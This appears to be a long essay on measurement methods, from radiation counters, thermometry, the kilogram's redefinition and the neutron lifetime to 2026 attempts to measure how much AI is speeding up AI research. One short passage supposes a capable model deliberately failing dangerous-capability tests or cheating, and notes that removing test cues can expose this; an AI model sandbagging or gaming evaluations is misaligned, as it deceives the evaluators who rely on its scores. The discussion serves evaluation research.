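The paralysable counter's reading peaks when *n*τ is 1 and then falls, so every reading below the peak fits two true rates. A reading of 1,494 could mean 1,786 particles a second or 30,000, almost 17 times as many. At 100,000 particles a second, the counter shows fewer than five, and someone relying on that reading could walk into a very dangerous room.

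Counting for longer doesn't help a technician tell the two true rates apart. After 100 seconds, the technician would know the reading to well within 1%, but both rates would fit it as well as before.

A second instrument can distinguish the two rates if it still works at the higher one. A less sensitive counter that has the same dead time but receives 1% as many particles would read about 18 a second in the weaker field and 291 in the stronger one. If the radiation comes from a small source, the technician could also step back with the original counter. At twice the distance, about a quarter as many particles would reach it. The reading would fall to about 430 if the true rate was 1,786, but rise to about 3,540 if it was 30,000.

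### What carries over to AI tests

Most saturated AI suites behave like a non-paralysable counter, because their scores rise towards a ceiling and stay there. But a score can also fall as ability rises, if a more capable model fails a test of dangerous capabilities on purpose or loses marks for cheating. In both cases, running more items of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not show whether the model was actually weak.

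A technician who knows the counter's dead time can calculate the two true radiation rates that could produce a given reading. People who evaluate AI models have no such formula, because nobody knows how a model's tendency to underperform or cheat changes with its ability. They can still change the test conditions, as the technician does. If a model does better once the clues that it is being tested are removed, its original score understated its ability.

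The Japanese agency's checks also apply to evaluation suites. On a saturated suite, the number of attempts a model needs and the cost of each solved task can keep falling after the score has stopped rising. Evaluators could record both from the start and decide in advance what pattern would make them distrust a score. METR partly relied on the trend with GPT-5.6 Sol, but evaluators should be wary of doing so because the agency's staff had similar grounds for accepting a magnitude of 7.9.

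AI evaluators lack an equivalent of the seismic moment. A fault has an area and a slip whether or not anyone records them, and they leave several kinds of evidence. After the Tohoku earthquake, satellite positioning showed that parts of the coast had sunk by up to about a metre, and tsunami arrival times indicated a source about 550 kilometres long and 200 wide. Seismologists could compare these results with the seismic waves because all of them depended on the same movement of rock. Bormann and Di Giacomo (2015), in *Earthquake*, point out that moment magnitude still rests on theoretical assumptions, but other physical evidence can expose a bad estimate.

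Researchers have no agreed quantity of this kind for general AI capability. Neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index measures one. If the two disagree, there may be no fact that would show which is right.

The difference is smaller for a narrow ability that produces results outside the test. For example, other people could check that Astra's attack on a hardened browser worked, whatever the benchmarks had shown. But an evaluator who needs to show that a model lacks an ability has nothing to measure that is like the fault's fixed area and slip.

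## How physics runs several measurement methods side by side

Seismologists could check a magnitude against the movement of a fault, but early thermometer makers could check a thermometer only against other thermometers, which gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 °C and a water thermometer read 26 °C, although all three matched at 0 °C and 100 °C.

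NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why this was hard to settle. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, an instrument maker needs a law connecting the two, but nobody can test that law without already knowing the temperature.

Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 °C and 100 °C should end up at 50 °C, so he could calculate what a thermometer ought to read. In a mixture that should have been at 40.0 on his 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. Mercury was clearly the most accurate, provided that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton disputed that assumption, and De Luc had no independent way to defend it.

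### Mercury below its freezing point

In December 1759, Joseph Adam Braun put a mercury thermometer into a mixture of snow and acid in St Petersburg. The reading fell to −100 °F, and in later trials to −244 °F and −352 °F. When he took the thermometer out, the mercury was solid. Braun had discovered that mercury freezes, but he went on treating the readings as real temperatures. Mercury shrinks sharply as it freezes, so the column had dropped much further than the cold alone would have taken it.

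*Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (Cavendish, 1783) reports that in one experiment at Hudson's Bay, a mercury thermometer sank to −450 °F in a mixture that was never colder than −46 °F.

Henry Cavendish had designed the apparatus to find mercury's true freezing point. It held a small mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury, and Thomas Hutchins put the cylinder into the freezing mixture. As long as the surrounding mercury was only partly frozen, it would stay at its freezing point and keep the inner thermometer at that temperature. The inner thermometer held steady at −40 °F for about half an hour, while another placed directly in the mixture kept falling. After correcting for a badly marked scale, Cavendish put the freezing point at −38⅔ °F, or −39.3 °C. The modern value is −38.8 °C.

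Hutchins also had two alcohol thermometers, which kept working in the cold and showed how cold the mixtures were. But an alcohol thermometer could have prevented the original discovery. Blagden, in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), points out that it would have sunk only a few degrees in Braun's mixture, and Braun might then have given up. The absurd readings from mercury made him look at the bulb.

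In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which converts heat at a junction of two metals into an electric current. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. But his value was about 1.7 °C too low, further from the modern value than Cavendish's earlier one. The agreement ruled out an error of hundreds of degrees, but not a small error shared by all the methods.

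### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

Mercury also fails at the hot end, because it boils at about 600 °F on the scale of the time, far below the temperatures potters work at. Josiah Wedgwood found descriptions such as "bright red" too vague, so he recorded which kiln he had used for each experiment and whether the piece had been at the bottom, middle or top. But these records were no use to anyone with a different kiln. His solution, described in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782), was to measure how much a small piece of clay shrank in the fire. He slid the cooled piece between two brass strips that gradually converged, and read off how far it went. The scale started at red heat and ran to 240 degrees, and his hottest furnace reached 160.

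The clay degrees had no known relation to Fahrenheit's, so two years later Wedgwood used the expansion of a piece of silver to connect the two scales (*An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, 1784). In boiling water and boiling mercury, each division on the silver's gauge corresponded to about 20 °F. He then heated the silver and the clay together in a large oven at two red heats.

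| | Clay scale | Silver gauge | Calculated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heat | 2¼ | 66 | 1,370 °F |
| Second heat | 6¼ | 92 | 1,890 °F |

Four clay degrees therefore seemed to equal 520 °F, or 130 °F each. Wedgwood applied this rate to all 240 degrees of the clay scale, 60 times the range he had compared.

The bridge was already wrong at its upper end. Silver melts at 1,763 °F, but Wedgwood's silver piece was still solid at what he calculated to be 1,890 °F. Extrapolation made the error much larger, as a comparison with later methods shows. The later figures, taken from NYU's notes on Chang, come from measuring things such as the expansion of platinum, the heating of air, and the amount of ice a hot object could melt.

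| Melting point | Wedgwood | Rival methods | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 °F | 1,000–2,233 °F | 1,763 °F |
| Copper | 4,587 °F | 1,450–2,548 °F | 1,984 °F |
| Gold | 5,237 °F | 1,301–2,590 °F | 1,948 °F |
| Cast iron | 17,977 °F | 1,601–3,479 °F | 2,100–2,190 °F |

Wedgwood even had silver melting at a higher temperature than copper, so his scale could get the order wrong as well as the distances.

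Chang points out that the rival methods were individually no better established than Wedgwood's. Each relied on an assumption, such as that platinum expands steadily or that a hot object's capacity for heat stays constant. Their main advantage was that they agreed with one another. The agreement was loose, with estimates for silver differing by more than 1,000 °F, but all their estimates were far below Wedgwood's, and the modern values fall within their ranges.

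Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* says that the scale of Wedgwood's clay pyrometer was the only one available to scientists across Europe, and that serious doubts about it arose only after his death in 1795. Without later methods to compare it with, people might have gone on believing that iron melts at 18,000 °F. The pyrometer was still very useful, according to Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood*, because a potter could repeat a firing by matching the clay reading, without knowing the Fahrenheit value.

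### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without first choosing a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, whatever the true temperature is.

Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal glass read 360.5 °C, and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Regnault then built air thermometers containing air at different densities and compared them up to about 340 °C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 °C.

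Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this did not prove the air thermometer correct. A type of instrument could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The test also can't show which of two types is better if both pass it. At 320 °C, a thermometer filled with a different gas, which NYU's notes call sulfuric acid, read nearly 3 °C lower than one filled with air. Regnault had a good reason to reject mercury, but a weaker one for preferring air to every other gas.

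### The International Temperature Scale of 1990

Even now, no single thermometer covers the whole temperature range, so metrologists, the scientists who maintain measurement standards, divide it between instruments. *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1989), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives four main definitions of temperature. Temperatures in kelvins (K) start at absolute zero, and 273.15 K is 0 °C.

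| Range | What defines the temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 5.0 K | The pressure of helium vapour above liquid helium |
| 3.0 to 24.6 K | A helium gas thermometer |
| 13.8 to 1,234.93 K (961.78 °C) | The electrical resistance of platinum |
| Above 1,234.93 K | The brightness of light from a hot body, using Planck's radiation law |

The scale assigns exact values to fixed points, such as the temperatures at which pure zinc and silver freeze, and laboratories calibrate the instruments at these points. They also use one instrument to calibrate the next. A gas thermometer needs three calibration temperatures, and a vapour-pressure thermometer provides the lowest, which is within the range that both can measure. AI evaluators need the same kind of overlap to link an old test suite to a harder one.

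Where two ranges overlap, a temperature can have two slightly different official values, one from each range's definition. BIPM gives the definitions equal status and says the differences have negligible practical importance in virtually all cases. Making the values match exactly would have complicated the scale for almost no benefit.

Metrologists have changed their choice of instruments as they found faults. The 1968 temperature scale used a thermocouple between about 631 °C and 1,064 °C, where Mangum and Furukawa (1990), in *Guidelines for Realizing the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)*, report that results were especially hard to reproduce. The 1990 scale replaced the thermocouple by extending the platinum thermometer's range up to 961.78 °C and using radiation above that.

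### The Planck constant and the kilogram

Temperature scales could improve a step at a time, but the redefinition of the kilogram required a single decision. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists wanted to define it instead by permanently fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant, *h*, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. If they chose a wrong value, the new kilogram would differ from the old one, and Bettin (2013), in *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants*, explains that most users were not supposed to notice the change.

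Two very different experiments could measure *h*. The first, the Kibble balance (earlier called the watt balance), compares mechanical power with electrical power. A coil hangs in a magnetic field and a current *I* through it supports a mass *m* against gravity, so *mg* = *BLI*, where *B* is the strength of the field and *L* the length of the wire. *B* and *L* are hard to measure precisely, so the experimenters then move the same coil through the field at a speed *v* and measure the voltage it generates, *U* = *BLv*. Combining the two equations removes both quantities:

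*mgv* = *UI*

The Planck constant, *h*, enters through the electrical measurements. One quantum effect gives voltages as known multiples of *h*/*e*, where *e* is the charge of an electron, and another gives resistances as known fractions of *h*/*e*². A current is a voltage divided by a resistance, so the power *UI* is proportional to (*h*/*e*)² ÷ (*h*/*e*²), which equals *h*.

The second experiment counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. The atoms form a regular crystal of cubes, with eight atoms to each cube. X-rays give the length *a* of a cube's side, so a sphere of volume *V* contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms. With the average mass of the silicon atoms in atomic units, this gives the Avogadro constant, the number of atoms or molecules in a mole. Physicists already knew the product of the Avogadro constant and *h* to within about 0.7 parts per billion, so they divided it by the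 Avogadro constant to get *h*.

A Kibble balance can give a wrong result if current leaks from the coil or if the weighing current disturbs the magnet. Neither problem affects measurements with a silicon sphere, where the main possible sources of error are imperfections in the crystal and uncertainty about its exact mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). Redefining the kilogram is usually described as having required at least three independent experiments to agree within their stated uncertainties.

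At first the methods did not agree. The table shows how far several results were from 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, the value that metrologists eventually fixed for the Planck constant. One part per billion corresponds to one microgram in a kilogram. The published values come from reports by NIST, the American standards laboratory, and from *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014). NRC and NMIJ are the Canadian and Japanese laboratories.

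| Result | Method | Difference from the fixed value (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2007 | Kibble balance | −187 |
| Avogadro project, 2011 | Silicon sphere | −2 |
| NRC, 2012 | Silicon, isotopes remeasured | +60 |
| NRC, 2014 | Kibble balance | +29 |
| NIST, 2014 | Kibble balance | −54 |
| NMIJ, 2014 | Silicon, isotopes remeasured | −6 |
| NIST, 2014 | Silicon, isotopes remeasured | +3 |
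| NIST, 2017 | New Kibble balance | −33 |

The 2007 result differed from the final value by more than five times its stated uncertainty of 36 parts per billion. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) says that NIST used the same apparatus for its 2007 and 2014 results. These results differ by about 133 parts per billion, nearly four times the uncertainty stated in 2007. If metrologists had fixed *h* from the 2007 value alone, the kilogram would have changed by almost 0.2 milligrams.

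The NRC silicon result of 2012 was misleading in a different way. It agreed with the laboratory's own Kibble balance, which looked like confirmation from two independent methods, but it was 62 parts per billion above the Avogadro project's result for the same material. The difference came from the measurement of the isotope mix. Because researchers knew which step to repeat, they could resolve this part of the dispute. *On new definitions of SI base units* (2014) notes that NMIJ and NIST both repeated the isotope measurement and supported the Avogadro project's result.

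Comparing the two methods could not have revealed every error, because both depended on masses calibrated against the metal cylinder, usually through the BIPM's working standards. When the BIPM compared those standards directly with the cylinder, it found that its mass unit was off by 35 micrograms. Any laboratory that relied on the affected calibrations would have had the same error in its value of *h*, whichever method it used.

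NIST then built a new balance and made more than 10,000 weighings. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) reports an uncertainty of 13 parts per billion, less than half that of NIST's previous determination. The improvement came from collecting more data, testing the magnet with masses up to 2 kilograms, and studying how the coil's speed affected current leaks. *The irony of the magnet system for Kibble balances* (2021) lists new determinations from Canada, France and China in 2017 as well.

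The General Conference on Weights and Measures approved the new definition in November 2018, and it took effect on 20 May 2019. The measurements still did not fully agree, since NIST's 2017 result was below the fixed value by about 2.4 times its stated uncertainty. But the remaining differences were tens of micrograms per kilogram, compared with almost 200 for the 2007 result.

A Kibble balance now measures mass instead of *h*, because *h* has an exact value by definition in these units. The old uncertainty in *h*, which *Measuring inertial mass with Kibble balance* (2022) puts at 10 parts per billion, has become an uncertainty in masses. If two laboratories disagree today, they get different masses for the same object, so metrologists still have a reason to keep more than one method.

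### The neutron lifetime

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. Two methods of measuring this lifetime disagree by about ten seconds, and nobody knows why.

In the bottle method, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after different times. If the lifetime is τ, the share left after time *t* is exp(−*t*/τ). After 1,000 seconds, 32.0% of the neutrons remain if the lifetime is 878.4 seconds and 32.4% if it is 888.0 seconds, so the dispute is over a difference of less than half a percentage point.

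In the beam method, physicists send a stream of neutrons through a trap that catches the protons from their decays. They divide the number of neutrons in the trap by the number of decays per second to get the lifetime. A neutron travelling at 1,000 metres a second crosses a one-metre trap in a thousandth of a second, so only about one in 900,000 decays inside it. A beam experiment also needs absolute counts of both neutrons and protons, whereas a bottle experiment needs only the ratio of two neutron counts. The smallest uncertainties are 0.3 seconds for bottles and 2.2 seconds for beams, according to *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025).

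| Method | What researchers measure | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle experiments (average of eight) | Surviving neutrons | 878.4 ± 0.5 |
| Beam experiments with proton counting (average) | Protons from decays | 888.0 ± 2.0 |
| Beam experiment at J-PARC in Japan | Electrons from decays | 877.2, +4.3 or −4.0 |
| Early universe | Helium in old gas | 873.0 ± 6.3 |

The gap between the first two rows is 4.6 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance if the stated uncertainties are right. An overlooked loss in either experiment could explain it. A bottle that loses neutrons through a leak or at its walls gives too short a lifetime, and a leak with an average escape time of about 81,000 seconds per neutron would account for the whole gap. A beam experiment that misses protons gives too long a lifetime, and missing 1.1% of them would have the same effect on the gap.

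A measurement could miss protons that take electrons from stray hydrogen molecules, because they become neutral atoms and escape from the trap. NIST scientists looked for signs of hydrogen in their data, and NIST reports in a January 2026 account in EIN Presswire's *Spotlight* that any effect on the lifetime would have been negligible.

New physics could also produce the gap. If about 1% of neutrons turned into undetectable particles, both measurements would be right, because bottle experiments would count every neutron that disappeared, while beam experiments would count only the ordinary decays, which produce protons.

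There are two arguments against this. First, the standard theory of particle physics describes ordinary decays, so its predicted decay rate should match the beam value if some neutrons also vanish unseen. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) notes that the theory's prediction is instead consistent with the bottle value. Second, the J-PARC experiment counts electrons from ordinary decays, so it should agree with the proton experiments. *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (Fuwa, 2024) instead reports that it agrees with the bottles and differs from the proton average by 2.3 standard errors. That difference is suggestive but could still be chance.

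Physicists have also tested one version of the idea, in which neutrons change into "mirror" neutrons from a hidden copy of the particle world. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland stored about 25 billion slow neutrons in a steel tank, for 180 seconds at a time, while varying the magnetic field. They found no sign of such changes, Dumé (2026) reported in August in *No show again for mirror neutrons*. The result rules out earlier hints of mirror neutrons for 99.98% of possible field directions, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers analyze 25 billion neutrons*. It doesn't rule out every kind of mirror matter.

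The helium estimate in the table comes from a third method, which has different sources of error. In the first minutes after the Big Bang, free neutrons decayed until the universe was cool enough for them to join into nuclei. A longer neutron lifetime would have left more neutrons and therefore more helium. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* uses helium measurements from the Large Binocular Telescope to calculate a lifetime of 873.0 seconds, 2.4 standard errors below the proton-counting value. The calculation assumes that the standard account of the early universe is correct.

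If the errors in the J-PARC and helium results are independent, the combined result is about 876 seconds with an uncertainty of 3.6 seconds, about three standard errors below the proton average. A problem with proton counting is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody has found a fault in that method, and two fairly imprecise results are weak grounds for dismissing it.

Physicists keep proposing new methods. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) describes a planned experiment that would send pulses of neutrons through very cold liquid helium. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026) describes using satellites to measure how the number of neutrons changes with altitude. It also suggests a new explanation for the lifetime puzzle based on Dicke coherence, a collective effect that can change how fast a group of particles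 decays.

### What the second method was worth

In all three cases, a second method exposed an error or a conflict that more readings from the first would probably have missed. Braun repeated his experiments every winter for years and still believed his false temperatures. Recording more decays in a beam experiment would shrink the statistical error around 888 seconds, but would not reveal a steady loss of protons.

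Finding the cause took further checks. People could break the bulb to see that the mercury was solid, and they could measure the silicon isotopes again. Neutron researchers have checked suspected causes one at a time, but so far they have only ruled causes out.

The drawbacks also differed. The 1990 temperature scale has small inconsistencies where its ranges overlap, and laboratories have to maintain several kinds of instrument. The Planck constant took much longer to settle. In 2011 the General Conference endorsed the plan to redefine the kilogram, and the change took effect eight years later. The delay did little harm because the old kilogram still worked, whereas a premature decision would have put a permanent jump into the world's unit of mass.

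Physicists need a value for the neutron lifetime before the dispute is resolved. The Particle Data Group, which compiles standard values for particle physics, uses only bottle experiments and now gives 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds. Including the proton-beam results and weighting each result by its precision would change this only slightly, to about 879.0 ± 0.5 seconds, because the bottle results are much more precise. A reader who saw only one of these figures would think the lifetime was known to within half a second, and would not know that the beam method gives an answer almost ten seconds longer.

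## The speed-up of AI research in 2026, measured in several ways

In 2026 several groups tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research, using benchmark scores, staff surveys, volumes of code and records of completed tasks. Within Anthropic alone, the results ranged from 1.9 times to 12 times. The speed was probably changing as the groups worked, so repeating a measurement later might give a different result.

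### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, they interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, and internal surveys and documents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive.

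The main measurement is how fast Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rises. The index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval because it includes doubts about what the index measures. METR notes in its report (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index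 has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

Anthropic's slow start could matter a great deal. If its earlier pace was a quarter below the industry's, 1.9 times that pace is only 1.4 times the industry's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the best models since late 2024.

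METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR's, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training compute growing any faster. But it makes the 80% figure harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

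Most of that evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR could publish its conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material.

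One reason to give METR's judgment some weight is that the evidence changed the minds of people who had been sceptical. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence as thin, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, thezvi writes.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. That month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. After METR's study came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed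 already.

The two sides may be counting different things. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. At the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to have doubled it. METR's interval includes that value, so its data don't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace.

| Total pace, compared with before | Pace due to AI, if AI explains 80% of the increase |
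|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times |
| 2.25 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times |

The word "sustained" adds another difficulty. Nobody can show that a doubling has lasted a year until the year is over, and by then the company has already made the extra progress.

Reports also go out of date faster when progress speeds up. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

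### A jump or a steeper slope

A capability index can rise faster than expected because progress has permanently sped up or because one model was unusually good. The difference matters for forecasts because only a permanent speed-up keeps widening the gap between the index and its old trend.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6, was more than eight months of ordinary progress ahead of it. On METR's scale, that gain would give Mythos Preview a time horizon of 87 hours, but METR's suite could only show that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

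The speed-up may have been a one-time jump in April 2026, worth six extra months of progress, with no change in the underlying pace. Or the pace of progress may have doubled in October 2025, with no jump. The table measures each model's gain since October 2025 in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since October 2025 | One-time jump | Doubled slope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
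| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

The largest difference is six months of progress, or seven points at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly seven points wide. One model's score therefore can't settle the question, and a developer releases only a few leading models a year.

A straight line fitted through the jump would also look like acceleration. If Anthropic had tested one model every two months from October 2025 to October 2026, the fitted line would rise 1.64 times as fast as the old trend, even though the slope was the same before and after the jump. That is close to the 1.7 times in Anthropic's safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5.

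METR's higher figure of 1.9 comes from adding unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. In thezvi's reading of the public charts, one can still argue for a single jump at Mythos by looking only at released models, but the unreleased ones rule that out.

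The three models favour a steeper slope, because they come late enough for the two explanations to predict different results. They don't rule out the other explanation, since there are only three of them, all from one company, and outsiders can't reproduce their benchmark results. Models built in quick succession may also share methods, so one good idea could have raised all three scores.

### OpenAI's record of research tasks

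OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates coding agents' success rate on real tasks from the company's researchers rather than on benchmarks. Between March and October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader groups, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

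OpenAI's measure is still well within its informative range, in the item response theory sense. It won't saturate the way a fixed suite does, because researchers keep supplying new tasks. But that also makes months hard to compare, since researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI warns.

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate substantially even if agents don't improve. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, and always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of their tasks, their overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. A shift toward harder tasks would instead hide some of the improvement. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported such a shift in September, with researchers giving agents longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes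 part of this problem, but two tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at those half as often as at the rest, a reported success rate of 46% would fall to 41% across all tasks. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention.

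Success at tasks also differs from progress in research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the people who trained GPT-6 Astra credited all its central ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. If ideas limit the pace of research, agents could double their success rate on other tasks without speeding it up much.

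### Why benchmark horizons are longer than internal ones

Naam used OpenAI's records and similar ones from Google to argue that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

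Those factors imply benchmark horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. Both are projections from index scores, not METR measurements, and rely on the rule of thumb that a gain of five points doubles the 80% horizon. An error of 3.5 points in a model's score would multiply or divide its factor by about 1.6. Naam's figure of roughly four hours for Mythos Preview at 80% is closer to a direct measurement. It is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure, though Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

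The two kinds of horizon also differ in whose working time they measure. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes a newcomer 160 minutes could then take an OpenAI researcher 16. At the full factor of ten, the gaps would shrink from 33 to 3.3 and from 41 to 4.1. Naam is right that some gap would remain, but most of the headline factor could come from the choice of whom to time.

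Real requests also lack the clear instructions and automatic checks of a benchmark. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and broken tools, and says the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions. Messiness that makes the work harder should stay in the comparison, because the benchmark leaves it out.

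A different clock would produce a constant gap, whereas Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. That is his stronger argument, but it depends on the 80% success rate. OpenAI's two published groups are enough for a rough check. Treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
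|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 89-day doubling time. The horizon at 80% success barely changed, because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. The 80% values are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups, so their close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

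Benchmark and internal horizons therefore measure different things, although both are expressed in minutes. A benchmark horizon describes what a model can do when the task is clear and a program can check the result. The internal horizon describes how much work a researcher can delegate and expect to get back finished, which is closer to what determines the speed of research. Neither can substitute for the other until someone times the same people on both kinds of task.

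### Surveys, trials and volumes of code

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company.

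A 2025 METR trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates. In it, 16 experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without, chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts. The models in that trial are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise.

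OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a trade that is easier to picture than a multiplier. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone willing to lose 40% of a team presumably thinks the other 60% can do at least as much with agents as the whole team could without them. If output is proportional to headcount, that implies agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive, though this is still based on opinion.

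Randomised trials avoid relying on self-report, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) found in its later study that programmers were choosing which tasks to submit, because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 without it. Trials therefore miss the tasks on which AI helps most, and they miss more of them as AI improves.

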